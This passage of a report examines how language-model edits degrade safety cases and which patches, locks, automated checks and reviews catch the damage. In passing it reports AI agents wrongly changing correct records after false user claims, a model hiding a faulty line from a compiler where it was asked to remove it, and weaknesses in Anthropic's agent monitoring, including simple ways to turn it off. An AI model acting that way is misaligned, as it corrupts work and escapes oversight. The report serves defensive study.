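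A round-trip score also doesn't measure the edit and its inverse separately. If the score falls, the researchers can't tell which of the two introduced the errors. A poor edit can also score well if it is easy to undo.

None of the 52 kinds of document is a safety case, and nobody checked or corrected the text between edits. A company with a competent reviewer would catch some of the errors before the next edit. But the documents were short and the instructions precise, so real work could be harder than the test.

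After its paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification in May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It reports a loss for strong models of roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. It says the test didn't measure whether the models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied. It also says the simple editing tools in one experiment, which had not improved the scores, don't represent commercial products. Many of those products add verification steps, specialised software and human oversight.

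These are fair points, and most of them are in the original paper. But Microsoft sells AI products, and its note doesn't measure how much the extra safeguards help, so they could prevent nearly all of the damage or little of it. For safety cases, the note at least makes clear that the scores describe unchecked edits.

### Clinical notes rephrased five times

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three small open models to rephrase notes from American hospital records. Like safety cases, these notes are professional prose. In one experiment, a model rephrased its own output for five rounds, and after each round the researchers trained software to make two kinds of prediction from the new text.

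One prediction was whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days, which depends mostly on how ill the patient is overall. Its accuracy was about the same after five rounds as after one. The other was which of about 8,000 diagnosis and procedure codes applied to the patient, which depends on small details. Its accuracy fell steadily, sometimes by a lot, but never collapsed.

So the text kept its general meaning but lost its details. The same could happen to a safety case. After five rewrites, a manager might still correctly understand that the pump has an air detector that works well, but a reviewer could no longer find out which firmware the engineers tested.

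The good result may overstate how accurately the models rephrased the notes. The researchers trained the software on rephrased notes and tested it on other rephrased notes, so it could have learned to compensate for errors that the models made consistently. Accurate predictions across thousands of patients also don't show that any one patient's note is still correct.

A single rewrite lost many details. In a small sample, Liu and colleagues split the notes into individual facts and checked them with Gemini 2.5. When Llama 3.1 rephrased a long note in one go, the new version supported only 31% of the original's facts, although 90% of its own statements were correct. When the model worked on pieces of about 150 words, the new version supported 79% of the original's facts, but the share of correct statements fell to 87%. The researchers suggest that a model working on a small piece fills gaps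 with plausible details because the real ones are in another piece.

Safety engineers who edit section by section would face a similar tradeoff. The model might keep more of each section, but it wouldn't have access to a definition or restriction stated 50 pages earlier. The models tested were small, older ones, and the prompts asked for a full rephrasing, so a light edit by a current model should lose much less.

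### A safety case revised for years

Anthropic's planned schedule would produce 10 to 20 risk reports in five years. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and each revision mistakenly changes the meaning of 0.5% of them, or about five claims. If nobody repairs the errors, about 95 claims will be wrong after 20 revisions (1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%). If reviewers catch four out of five errors before each version is released, only about 20 will be wrong. The real rates are unknown, but the calculation shows why checking between edits matters and why DELEGATE-52 can't predict the results of a process that includes such checks.

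The sentence at the start of this section changed a little at a time, so reviewers should compare each new edit with the last version whose claims somebody checked against the evidence, as well as with the latest draft. After a few years, most of the differences from the checked version will be intentional, and the comparison will become tedious. The company would then have to check the claims against the evidence again and compare later edits with the newly checked version.

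Over several years, some review comments will be wrong too, and a model may act on them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how AI agents respond when someone wrongly tells them that correct work contains an error. In one case, a user claimed that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. In the governing records, 0.92 was the approved rate for the period, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change it. That model made this kind of destructive correction in 35% of its runs. Grok 4.5 also accepted the false claim about the exchange rate, but its run ended before the file changed.

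A new reviewer of a safety case might comment that the detector "surely passed all 1,200 trials". A model asked to address all the comments could add that claim to the text, and the next reviewer would see a figure that a colleague seemed to have confirmed.

Companies could also use round trips to test models on their own confidential documents, without needing an answer key. For example, a manufacturer could ask a model to reorganise an old chapter by component instead of by hazard, then to change it back, and compare the result with the original claim by claim. Because failures are rare but large, one good result would mean little, and engineers would need to repeat the test with many chapters and different kinds of edit. The test would also miss errors that arise when people ask for a shorter or more convincing chapter, because those edits have no inverse.

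## Limiting what the model may change

An edited safety case is easier to check if the model could have changed only a few words of it. Telling a model to preserve the original helps, as *When Models Edit Too Much* found for code. Models still often go beyond a request for minimal edits, but software can block a change outright.

### Patch edits

In a patch edit, the model returns something like this:

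> Find: "This supports the claim"
>
> Replace with: "This result supports the claim"

This protects the text outside the patch. But the model can write anything inside it, so it could still change "supports" to "confirms" or add a test that nobody ran.

When a model rewrites a whole text to edit it, most of what it writes is text it could have left alone. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) examined 482 edits to short documents and computer programs. Depending on the collection of edits, between 74% and 98% of the correct edited text consisted of whole lines from the original.

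*Reviser* (2026) compared the two kinds of edit using pairs of small models of equal size, trained on the same data from different starting points. One model in each pair wrote only its changes, and the other rewrote the text. On a standard set of editing tasks, the model that wrote only its changes scored 7.2 points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million.

The patching models' lead came from sentences with biased wording that the models had to make neutral. The rewriting models scored 49.0 and 57.2 on these, and the patching models scored 66.5 and 68.7. Returning every sentence unchanged would have scored 69.1, so the patching models did better mainly because they changed less. An engineer wants that for a finished claim, but not for a sentence that needs fixing. These models are very small by current standards, and the lead was smaller for the larger pair,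 so a commercial model might gain less from patching.

Patches can also change the wrong text. When Liu wrote correct edits in find-and-replace form, only 81–94% of them produced the right document, because the search text sometimes occurred more than once. In a safety case that describes 40 hazards in similar wording, a patch meant for hazard 31 could change hazard 12. Software should reject any patch whose search text doesn't occur exactly once in the document.

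Line numbers avoid this ambiguity, but they have to be exact. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in correct edits by up to one line, only 15% of the edits still gave the right result. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), which studied code, found that find-and-replace patches can also fail if the document contains the same characters that mark where a patch begins and ends.

### When tools made editing worse

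The losses in DELEGATE-52 came from models that wrote out whole documents, so tools for making smaller changes might be expected to help. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tested this by giving four models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse, by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions:

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made only by running code |
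|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

The researchers give two reasons. First, the models called tools about 8 to 12 times per task and had to process two to five times as much input, and models tend to do worse with longer inputs. Second, the tasks required understanding the text, so a short program could rarely do the whole job. The models therefore made most edits by writing files themselves, which limited how much the tools could help.

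The two models that ran code most often lost about 3 points, and the other two lost 8 or 9. This is consistent with precise tools helping the models that use them, but four models are too few to establish it, and the two that lost least were also the stronger models.

The researchers caution that their setup was basic and unoptimised. It also had no dedicated patch tool, and many of the tasks involved reorganising an entire document, which is hard to do with patches. The experiment shows that access to tools doesn't make a model edit precisely, but it provides little evidence about systems that accept only patches.

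### Locked words

A lock makes the software reject any patch that alters certain words. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested a related control on short research papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that compiles a text file into a PDF. The model may replace up to 40 consecutive lines. The software accepts the patch only if the paper still compiles, every citation is already in the paper or its bibliography, and every experimental number appears in a log of the results. Otherwise, it keeps the last good version.

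Yang's main comparison of PatchWrite with whole-section rewriting covers 192 repairs. For the rewriting, Yang used a script instead of a language model, and the script deliberately changed 12 to 16 in an unrelated sentence about a "12-layer" model every time. PatchWrite always preserved that sentence, but the comparison can't show how often a real model would change it.

In a second experiment, real models had to repair the same 192 planted faults. The software accepted 75% of Qwen3.7-Plus's patches. All the rejected patches involved two kinds of fault where the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the software didn't allow. After Yang added an explanation of how to delete a line, the software accepted every patch, but the share of accepted patches that passed a strict test for fixing the fault fell from 94% to 85%. In 24 cases the model had hidden the faulty line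 from the compiler instead of removing it. The software accepted 87.5% of the patches from a second model, Kimi K2.6, and 91% of those fixed the fault.

When asked to remove an invented citation, Qwen replaced it with a real one that belonged to a different claim in the same paper. The software accepted the patch because it checked only that the citation existed. In a safety argument, the same check would let a model cite the pump's battery report as evidence for the air detector. A list of permitted numbers has the same weakness, since a model could move one hazard's test result to another. Locking each number and citation in its place would prevent both errors.

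If the model's patch fails, PatchWrite rewrites the whole section so that the job still finishes. This brings back the risk that patching was meant to avoid, so a tool that edits safety cases should leave the text unchanged when a patch fails.

The papers were very short, and Yang is affiliated with the company that uses PatchWrite in its product. Yang also protected only numbers and citations. A safety case would need locks on conditions, obligation words such as "shall", and words that state how strongly the evidence supports a claim. These locks would stop a model from changing "supports" to "confirms". They would also preserve any mistake in the locked words, so an engineer has to be able to remove the locks.

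### Approving the claims before the wording

Locks don't suit updates that are meant to change the facts. For these updates, *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) separates deciding what to add from writing it. A model first splits the new sources into individual claims and compares them with the document. It drops claims that the document already contains, flags those that contradict it, and assigns the rest to sections. A person can approve or reject the resulting list before the model rewrites the affected sections.

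A list of proposed changes could have exposed the firmware error. An engineer reading it would have seen "TR-14 tested firmware 2.4" as a new claim and could have asked which source it came from.

Martin and Van Durme tested the method on English Wikipedia articles, using articles in other languages as sources. It left an average of 11 separate changes to review per article. When the model was given all the claims unfiltered, it left 25, even though it added less text. In a second test, on reports that needed updating, rewriting each report from scratch preserved only 37% of the old text and left 56 changes to review, while the claims-first method preserved 96% and left about 20.

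An edit can keep most of the words and still lose some of the claims. The revised Wikipedia articles kept 97% of the original text, but an automated checker found only 95% of the original claims in them. It also found source support for only 88% of the claims in the revised articles. Some of these apparent errors may be the checker's mistakes. But the model still rewrote entire sections, so it could have altered approved claims while putting them into prose. Nobody reviewed the lists in these experiments, so the study can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch.

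### Assurance-case editors with built-in models

If an argument is stored as separate elements, an editor can let the model change the wording of one claim without giving it access to the evidence or the arrows that connect the elements. This protects the structure, but the new wording can still make the claim too strong for its evidence. Editing a context box can also change the scope of every claim that inherits it.

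*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that puts unusually strict limits on the model, though the editor isn't an assurance-case tool. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into claims, evidence, the rules that connect them, support for those rules, qualifiers and rebuttals. Arguments extracted from the source documents go into a record that nobody can change during the analysis. People work on a separate graph, and the model can only propose changes to it. A proposed change takes effect when a person accepts it.

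The software also restricts which elements can be linked. For example, a qualifier can be attached only to a claim. In the pump argument, "in adult use" would be a separate qualifier, so a proposal to delete it would be easier to notice than three missing words in a paragraph. But the software can't check whether a permitted link is justified, and a person could still promote a bad proposal. The study had only four expert participants, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, so it provides little evidence about error rates.

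*SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents an online editor for GSN. Users can draw and edit diagrams by hand, or have GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fill in a template with details of their system. The editor can also turn a written argument into a diagram and detect which template an argument follows. The template guides what the model generates, but the paper doesn't describe a way to lock an element or an approval step before the model's text enters the case.

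The paper evaluated only template detection, on five systems, and did not test whether the tool can edit a claim safely. The results depended heavily on how similar a case had to be to its template. With a similarity threshold of 0.4, the tool found every template except one of the two used for an underwater vehicle, but at 0.8 it found none.

Stricter editors for GSN seem feasible. *OntoGSN* (2025) translates version 3 of the GSN standard into formal, machine-readable classes and rules, and includes a converter for an existing assurance-case program. An editor built on it could reject a patch that breaks the notation, such as one that marks a piece of evidence as supported by a claim.

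But a model can follow the notation and still put the invented report TR-15 in a circle. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) criticises most existing generation methods for relying on what the model learned in training instead of the product's own documents, which it says can produce well-formed but unsound arguments. An editor that accepted references only from the company's list of reports would reject TR-15, but it would still accept a citation to the wrong report on that list.

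### One purpose, a short passage and a fresh start

An engineer should declare one purpose for each edit, because a reviewer can then question any change that doesn't serve it. If the purpose is to correct spelling, a new restriction on the claim doesn't belong. DELEGATE-52 also found that tasks combining several operations were harder for models than tasks with only one. But an edit with a single purpose can still do harm, as when making the version numbers consistent produced the firmware error.

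Having a model edit a short passage limits how much it can damage at once, and GPT 5.4 kept more of short documents than of long ones. But a correct change in one place can make the text wrong elsewhere. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six models that could read an entire document but edit only the relevant section. On average, 64% of the cross-references were correct afterwards.

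LEDGER first maps which parts of the document refer to or depend on one another. For each edit, it gives the model the section to change and the parts connected to it, then checks whether the references still work. This raised the average share of correct cross-references to 77% and a broader consistency score from 57% to 76%, but the edits still left many inconsistencies. The scoring isn't entirely clear, because the share of edits that met all the criteria was higher than the score for any single criterion.

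LEDGER uses a language model to find most of these connections, so it can miss some. In a GSN diagram, engineers have already drawn many of them as arrows. Before a model edits a claim, software could follow the arrows and list the other claims that someone needs to check.

Starting each edit from the approved version stops the model from building on an earlier, unreviewed mistake. It doesn't remove errors already in the approved version, and two edits that start from the same version may conflict. Suppose one edit deletes the definition of "air-in-line detector" from chapter 2 because chapter 5 repeats it, and another deletes it from chapter 5 because chapter 2 has it. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they remove the definition. Someone has to check the edits again after combining them.

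### The procedure, using the pump

No published study seems to have tested all of these controls together on a safety case. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Open a new session with the last approved version, and leave out any unreviewed drafts.
2. Write down one purpose for the edit.
3. Give the model a short passage, the definitions it depends on and the reports it cites.
4. Lock the important words. Software can find figures, identifiers and words such as "shall". An engineer has to mark conditions, names of parts, and words that set the scope or strength of a claim.
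5. Ask for separate patches, each with the old words, the new words and a reason. Allow the model to return a question or no patches at all.
6. Use software to reject any patch that changes a locked word, adds a figure or identifier, or has old words that don't occur exactly once.
7. Send the remaining patches and any questions to an engineer who knows the evidence.
8. Apply the accepted patches to the approved version, then check the whole draft before anyone approves it.

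If the model is allowed to ask questions, it doesn't have to guess. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for revising computer science papers that has a similar option. The system can drop an invalid criticism, fix the problem a valid one identifies, or mark the problem as needing the author.

Suppose an engineer asks for the pump passage to be easier to read, with no change to its claims. The locked words are in bold:

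> In bench tests of **firmware 2.3**, the **air-in-line detector** stopped the pump in **1,196 of 1,200 trials** (**report TR-14**). This **supports** the claim that the **detector limits** air infusion **in adult use, provided the line filter is fitted**.

That locks 22 of the 38 words. The title page, which the engineer also supplied, says "firmware 2.4". The model proposes five patches:

| Proposed patch | Software | Engineer |
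|---|---|---|
| "This supports" becomes "This result supports" | Passes | Accepts, because it is clearer |
| "supports" becomes "confirms" | Rejects, locked word | |
| "firmware 2.3" becomes "firmware 2.4" | Rejects, locked words | Receives a question about whether anyone has tested 2.4 |
| "bench tests" becomes "tests" | Passes | Refuses, because readers might assume the tests took place in a hospital |
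| "This supports" becomes "This fully supports" | Passes | Refuses, because the detector missed four times |

The software misses the last two changes because nobody locked "bench" and adding "fully" leaves every locked word intact. A model could also write "This no longer supports" without changing a locked word. The engineer could prevent all of these changes by locking every sentence that states a claim or a test result and letting the model edit only the explanations around them. That would also block the harmless addition of "result", but protecting the claims matters more than making a sentence slightly clearer.

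## Automated checks on the edited text

The locks described above protect only the words somebody has marked, so they let "fully supports" through. Software can also check every change by comparing the finished text with the approved version and the evidence. The simplest checks look up a report number in a list and are almost never wrong about the one thing they test. The most interpretive checks use a language model to judge whether an argument still holds. These can find subtler damage, but they also make mistakes.

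### Looking up every reference

This check needs the edited text and the company's list of reports, with each report's title, date and subject. Software extracts every report number, clause number, link, cross-reference and quotation, looks each one up, and returns those it can't find. In the damaged pump passage, it would return TR-15.

If the company has a TR-15 about the battery, the lookup succeeds even though the citation is wrong. The software should print each report's title next to the sentence that cites it, so that an engineer sees "Battery discharge tests" beside a claim about air. Likewise, comparing the citation number in Deloitte's report with the name of the case would have exposed the unrelated migration case, and searching the court order would have shown that it didn't contain the quotation.

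Carefully prepared safety documents contain these slips too. In June, Anthropic (2026) fixed a broken link in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, after one day because the card had credited that model with a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6. The changelogs don't record whether people or models made these errors. A search of saved transcripts could have caught the misattributed quotation.

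The same correction updated the findings of an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of its report. A lookup would normally miss outdated findings because the old version of a report still exists, so the list has to record which version is current.

### Comparing figures and small words

The next check extracts the figures, units, negations and obligation words from the old and new versions of each sentence and reports every difference. Its word list might include "not", "no", "unless", "only", "all", "may", "shall", "should" and "must". It would catch the changes from firmware 2.3 to 2.4 and from "shall" to "should".

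The software has to compare the original and edited text sentence by sentence. If a model swaps the test results for hazards 12 and 31, the chapter still contains the same numbers, so comparing the numbers in whole chapters would miss the error.

Software that compares numbers in the original and edited text should convert units, so that 0.2 litres matches 200 millilitres. But it should match a count only with another count. If it converted "1,196 of 1,200" to a percentage, it would accept "99.7%" as a match, even though the edit removed the sample size.

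The check also misses edits that change a sentence's meaning but keep its small words. The reversed sentence about false alarms, for example, contains one "not" both before and after the edit. A model can also negate a claim with a word that isn't on the list, such as "lacks" or "fails".

Comparing the text before and after an edit can't find a contradiction that was already there. Anthropic's June changelog records an example in which the system card's summary had described the alignment risk as "low", but section 2.4 described it as "very low". To find this, software would have to compare the summary with the section, and somebody would first have to record that both statements describe the same risk.

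A third correction in that changelog resembles the firmware error. The card described a change to how one test was graded, but the published scores came from runs that hadn't used the change yet. Software could catch this only if each published score included a record of the grading version used.

### Testing for added and lost content

An entailment check takes the old and new passages, along with any definitions they depend on, and runs in two directions:

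1. To find added content, it asks whether the old passage guarantees each new sentence.
2. To find lost content, it asks whether the new passage guarantees each old sentence.

For each sentence in the original and edited passages, a language model usually judges whether the other passage entails it, contradicts it, or does neither. The software then lists every sentence that the other passage doesn't entail. The model should compare each sentence with the whole of the other passage, because an edit may have moved information from one sentence to another.

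Checking whether the original text entails the edited text can't detect a deletion, because a text entails every part of itself. In Liu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1's rewrites of long clinical notes left out most of the original facts, but a company that ran only this check would have thought the rewrites were fairly good.

The table shows the results of applying the checks to seven damaged versions of the pump's safety case. These results assume that TR-15 doesn't exist and, optimistically, that the entailment check never makes a mistake.

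| Damage | Reference lookup | Figures and small words | Added content | Lost content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trials and report TR-15 | Flags | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| "Bench tests confirm that the air-in-line detector reliably limits air infusion" | Passes | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Firmware 2.3 becomes 2.4 | Passes | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| "Detector" becomes "air protection system" in the claim | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flags |
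| Sentence about saline and fat emulsions deleted | Passes | Flags "all" | Passes | Flags |
| Reversed sentence about false alarms | Passes | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "Shall" becomes "should" | Passes | Flags | Passes | Flags |

The fourth row is the least obvious. The new claim follows from the old one, because if the detector limits air infusion, so does the system that contains it. But the system could limit air infusion with its filter instead, so the new claim doesn't imply that the detector does. Only the check for lost content flags this edit.

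The simpler checks are worth running even though the two entailment checks together flag every row, because in practice an entailment check makes mistakes that a program comparing "2.3" with "2.4" doesn't. Small differences in certainty are particularly hard to judge, and even the people in Belem and colleagues' study often disagreed about them.

An entailment check also flags changes that the engineers intended, such as adding a new test result that the old text doesn't entail. If the approved version contains a false claim, an edit that preserves it will pass in both directions.

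### Checking the structure of the argument

Checks on individual sentences miss errors caused by edits elsewhere in the document. For example, deleting "adult" from a context box near the top of a GSN diagram changes the meaning of the claims below it, but those claims all pass because their wording stays the same.

A structure check treats the argument as a set of linked elements. Its simplest rules, which concern the notation, require that every claim lead to evidence or carry the mark for unfinished work, and that no claim support itself through a loop. When an element changes, the software follows the arrows and lists every claim that depends on it. The list for the deleted "adult" would contain everything beneath the box.

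The check becomes more useful if each piece of evidence has its own record. The record for TR-14 might list a bench test of the air-in-line detector, with firmware 2.3 and saline. Software can compare these entries with the claim that cites the report, and would flag "firmware 2.4" and "air protection system". Unlike a comparison of two versions, it would also flag a mismatch that had been in the document for years.

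The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the risk that models act on goals or tendencies their developer wouldn't accept. It has eight numbered claims, compared with four in the sabotage section of February's report. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first one, about the models' limited covert capabilities, were false. An edit to that claim should therefore trigger a check of all the claims that rely on it.

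The blogger also points out an apparent inconsistency. Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low", but its eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Software could flag this with a simple rule that the overall risk can't be rated lower than any of its parts. A person would then have to decide whether it is a real error, because Anthropic uses the eighth claim to justify limiting its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally. If the overall rating excludes engineered misalignment, the two ratings are compatible.

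An argument can follow the notation and still be weak. Yu and colleagues describe safety researcher Tim Kelly's four-stage review process, which the GSN standard uses. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the notation, checks that it says enough to be assessed, and then tries to defeat it. Ordinary software can do most of the second stage, but the other stages require someone or something to understand the text.

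### Asking a model to review the text

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* provides some evidence against only asking a model whether the old and new versions are equivalent, instead of running these checks. The paper compared its own specialised scoring functions, which measured the losses over repeated edits, with several generic measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 acting as a judge. The generic measures explained at most 25% of the variance in the specialised scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

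A correlation of 0.5 means that documents with more damage tend to get lower scores, but the judge can easily rank a badly damaged one above a nearly intact one. The researchers treated their own scores as the standard, though, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. A judge that lists every changed claim also seems better suited to finding a single wrong digit than one that gives a document one overall score.

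Software calculated the specialised scores by converting each document into structured fields, such as a recipe's ingredients and quantities, and comparing them. The researchers checked that the score fell in proportion to the content they removed or corrupted. Engineers could split a safety claim in the same way, into seven fields: the part tested, the version, the count, the source, the strength of support, the scope and the condition. The model would only have to fill in these fields for each version of the claim, and ordinary software would compare them. If the model filled in a field wrongly, an engineer could see which one.

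Yu and colleagues tested models on a broader task, reviewing GSN safety cases and other assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, then used the rules to write prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of these four models, all now old, DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second.

The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported problems that did not exist, and some of their comments were too generic to help the developers. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, so their results are hard to apply to an edited document. A review can describe nine problems clearly and in detail and still miss an incorrect firmware version. To know whether a model can catch bad edits,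 researchers would have to insert some and count how many it finds.

Editors can also ask a model for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters. Gohar and Lutz's *CoDefeater* (2024) reported an early test of this on two systems. The models' output included some defeaters that the engineers already knew about and some plausible new ones. For the pump, one defeater might be that fluids other than saline may not have been tested. An earlier edit deleted that same doubt, so a defeater check can sometimes recover lost content without the old version.

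It could also produce 50 other questions, such as whether the pump works at high altitude. Some would be worth asking, but few would relate to the edit. Running the same request on both versions would help, because a doubt that applies only to the new text probably comes from the edit.

Models can be good at this kind of comment. Thezvi describes reading that an outside tester had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, none as severe as those the company already knew about. The blogger found this reassuring until Claude Opus, which was helping to edit the post, pointed out that it wasn't, presumably because the known weaknesses are worse.

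A reviewing model should report problems without correcting them, because any correction is another edit that needs checking. For each problem, it should also quote the relevant words from both the original and the edited text. Software can then discard any comment whose quotations don't appear in the documents, which removes some of the problems the model made up.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

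Anthropic has used a model to review part of a real safety document, and published the result as section 2.20 of its August 2026 report, at the end of its case that the risk from misalignment is low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, internal documents and its codebase, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

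The reviewer began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It then judged the section candid and largely faithful to what people inside the company believed, and made three criticisms.

According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the review's first objection concerned a passage that relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. The mechanism had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research, so the review called the passage "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that some of Anthropic's evaluations had leaked into training data, and that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment when it could have published an abstracted version.

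Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time, but it published the report anyway. A check that finishes too late for fixes can only add a warning, so companies should run it on an earlier draft.

These criticisms seem more useful than the generic comments in Yu and colleagues' study, probably in large part because of the access. Nobody could learn from the draft alone what a fully redacted incident involved. But a reader could have made part of the first criticism just by carefully comparing two chapters. Thezvi notes that the review cites section 5.2.6, where Anthropic describes how the filters failed. Another chapter of the report relied on that mechanism anyway.

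The review's favourable verdict is weaker evidence. Clubic reports that Claude found no statement that it believed the authors knew to be false. This tests honesty, so a false fact from an unchecked edit would pass, because the authors wouldn't know it was there. Nobody outside the company can tell what the review missed. There is also a conflict of interest, which disclosure doesn't remove, because Mythos 5 is one of the models the section assesses. If the section were wrong and the model did have harmful hidden goals, its review would be very weak evidence.

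METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the same section from outside. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing and they kept their conclusions. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR was far more independent than Claude but saw much less. A reviewer with only the report can find a gap in the reasoning, but has to trust the company about what its internal records contain.

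### Counting the false alarms

A checker can catch most of the harmful edits even though most of its alarms are false. For example, if a model changes 300 sentences in a safety case and 6 of the changes are harmful, a checker that catches 80% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise about 5 correct alarms and 29 false ones.

- It correctly flags 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 sentences, or about 5.
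- It wrongly flags 294 × 0.1 = 29.4 sentences, or about 29.
- It misses 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 sentences, or about 1.

An engineer would have to read about 34 flagged sentences to find 5 harmful ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. That is still much less work than reading 300 sentences, but after a dozen false alarms the engineer may start dismissing flagged sentences without reading them.

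The check reduces the risk without removing it, so a safety case may still be damaged even if the checker flags nothing. Among the 266 sentences that it doesn't flag, about 0.45% are harmful, down from 2% before the check. If the checker's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all six harmful sentences is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Harmless changes are much more common than harmful ones, so the false alarm rate strongly affects what share of the alarms are real. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless changes, it would raise about 6 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. Exact checks help because they rarely flag a number that hasn't changed.

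Companies often add a second stage to filter the alarms from the first. Anthropic does this when it monitors AI agents inside the company. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. Checking edits is a different task, but it has the same tradeoff. If a filter leaves the engineer only two alarms to read, it may have discarded the one about the firmware.

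Reviewers can also reduce their reading by sorting alarms by likely cause. When Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search those exchanges for harmful content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 transcripts chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

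If an engineer sorted alarms about a safety case in a similar way, setting aside those that the purpose of the edit explains, they would wrongly set aside the alarm in the firmware example. The purpose was to make the version numbers consistent, which explains why "2.3" became "2.4" in the test passage. Reading a random sample of the dismissed alarms, as Anthropic's staff did, gives some protection, but alarms about test results should never be set aside.

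### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

A second checker is only useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company adds one with the same 80% and 10% rates to the hypothetical example:

| Arrangement | Harmful changes caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 4.8 | 1.2 | 29.4 |
| Two with independent errors, either can raise an alarm | 5.8 | 0.2 | 55.9 |
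| Two with independent errors, both must agree | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Two with identical errors | 4.8 | 1.2 | 29.4 |

Real models' misses would probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. If the second checker missed half of the harmful changes that the first one missed, instead of a fifth, the pair would miss 0.6 harmful changes on average.

A checker trained similarly to the editing model may also miss its errors. If training led the editing model to prefer "confirms" to "supports", the checker may share that preference and approve the change. Some results already described point to this risk. Models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did, and in Huber and Niklaus's study, models gave the rewritten arguments higher marks for persuasiveness.

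Anthropic reports that it asked Mythos 5, an unreleased model called Model 2 and some earlier models, all from the Claude family, to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring. According to thezvi, none of them mentioned the weaknesses Anthropic had identified, which include simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Adding another Claude model wouldn't have helped. But the models may have lacked the information they needed, and a model from another company might have missed the weaknesses too.

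None of this shows how much more a checker from a different model family would catch. The worry about training also applies across companies, because developers train on much of the same text and often on similar human ratings. Using a different family for the check is still sensible, since it takes little extra effort. Starting a new session is sensible too, so that the checker doesn't see the editor's reasons for each change before judging it.

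To measure how often two checkers miss the same errors, a manufacturer could plant 100 harmful changes in old chapters of its own documents, run both checkers, and count the changes that both miss. If each checker misses 20 and their errors are independent, about 4 changes should get past both. If 15 get past both, the second checker adds little.

Planted errors also show whether a check is running at all. The filters that were supposed to keep the alignment research out of Anthropic's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. The reference material that the filters searched for was also mostly code for running the experiments, and it left out most of the published transcripts that the company wanted to exclude. Some copies of the research also lacked the tags that marked it for exclusion, because they predated the tags.

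A broken check produces an empty list, just as a working one does when the safety case has no errors. The simplest protection is to include a known bad passage in every run, such as the one with TR-15, and to reject the whole run if the software doesn't flag it. The engineers should change the passage from time to time, because a check that still finds an invented report may have stopped comparing version numbers.

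## Human review, approval and correction

Automated checks flag sentences for an engineer to review, but many of the flags are false alarms, and the checks may miss a few harmful changes. Somebody then has to decide whether the edited version should replace the approved one. Studies, mostly from medicine, suggest that people often approve machine output that contains serious errors, so a company needs to design the review as carefully as the edit.

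### Why reviewers miss damage

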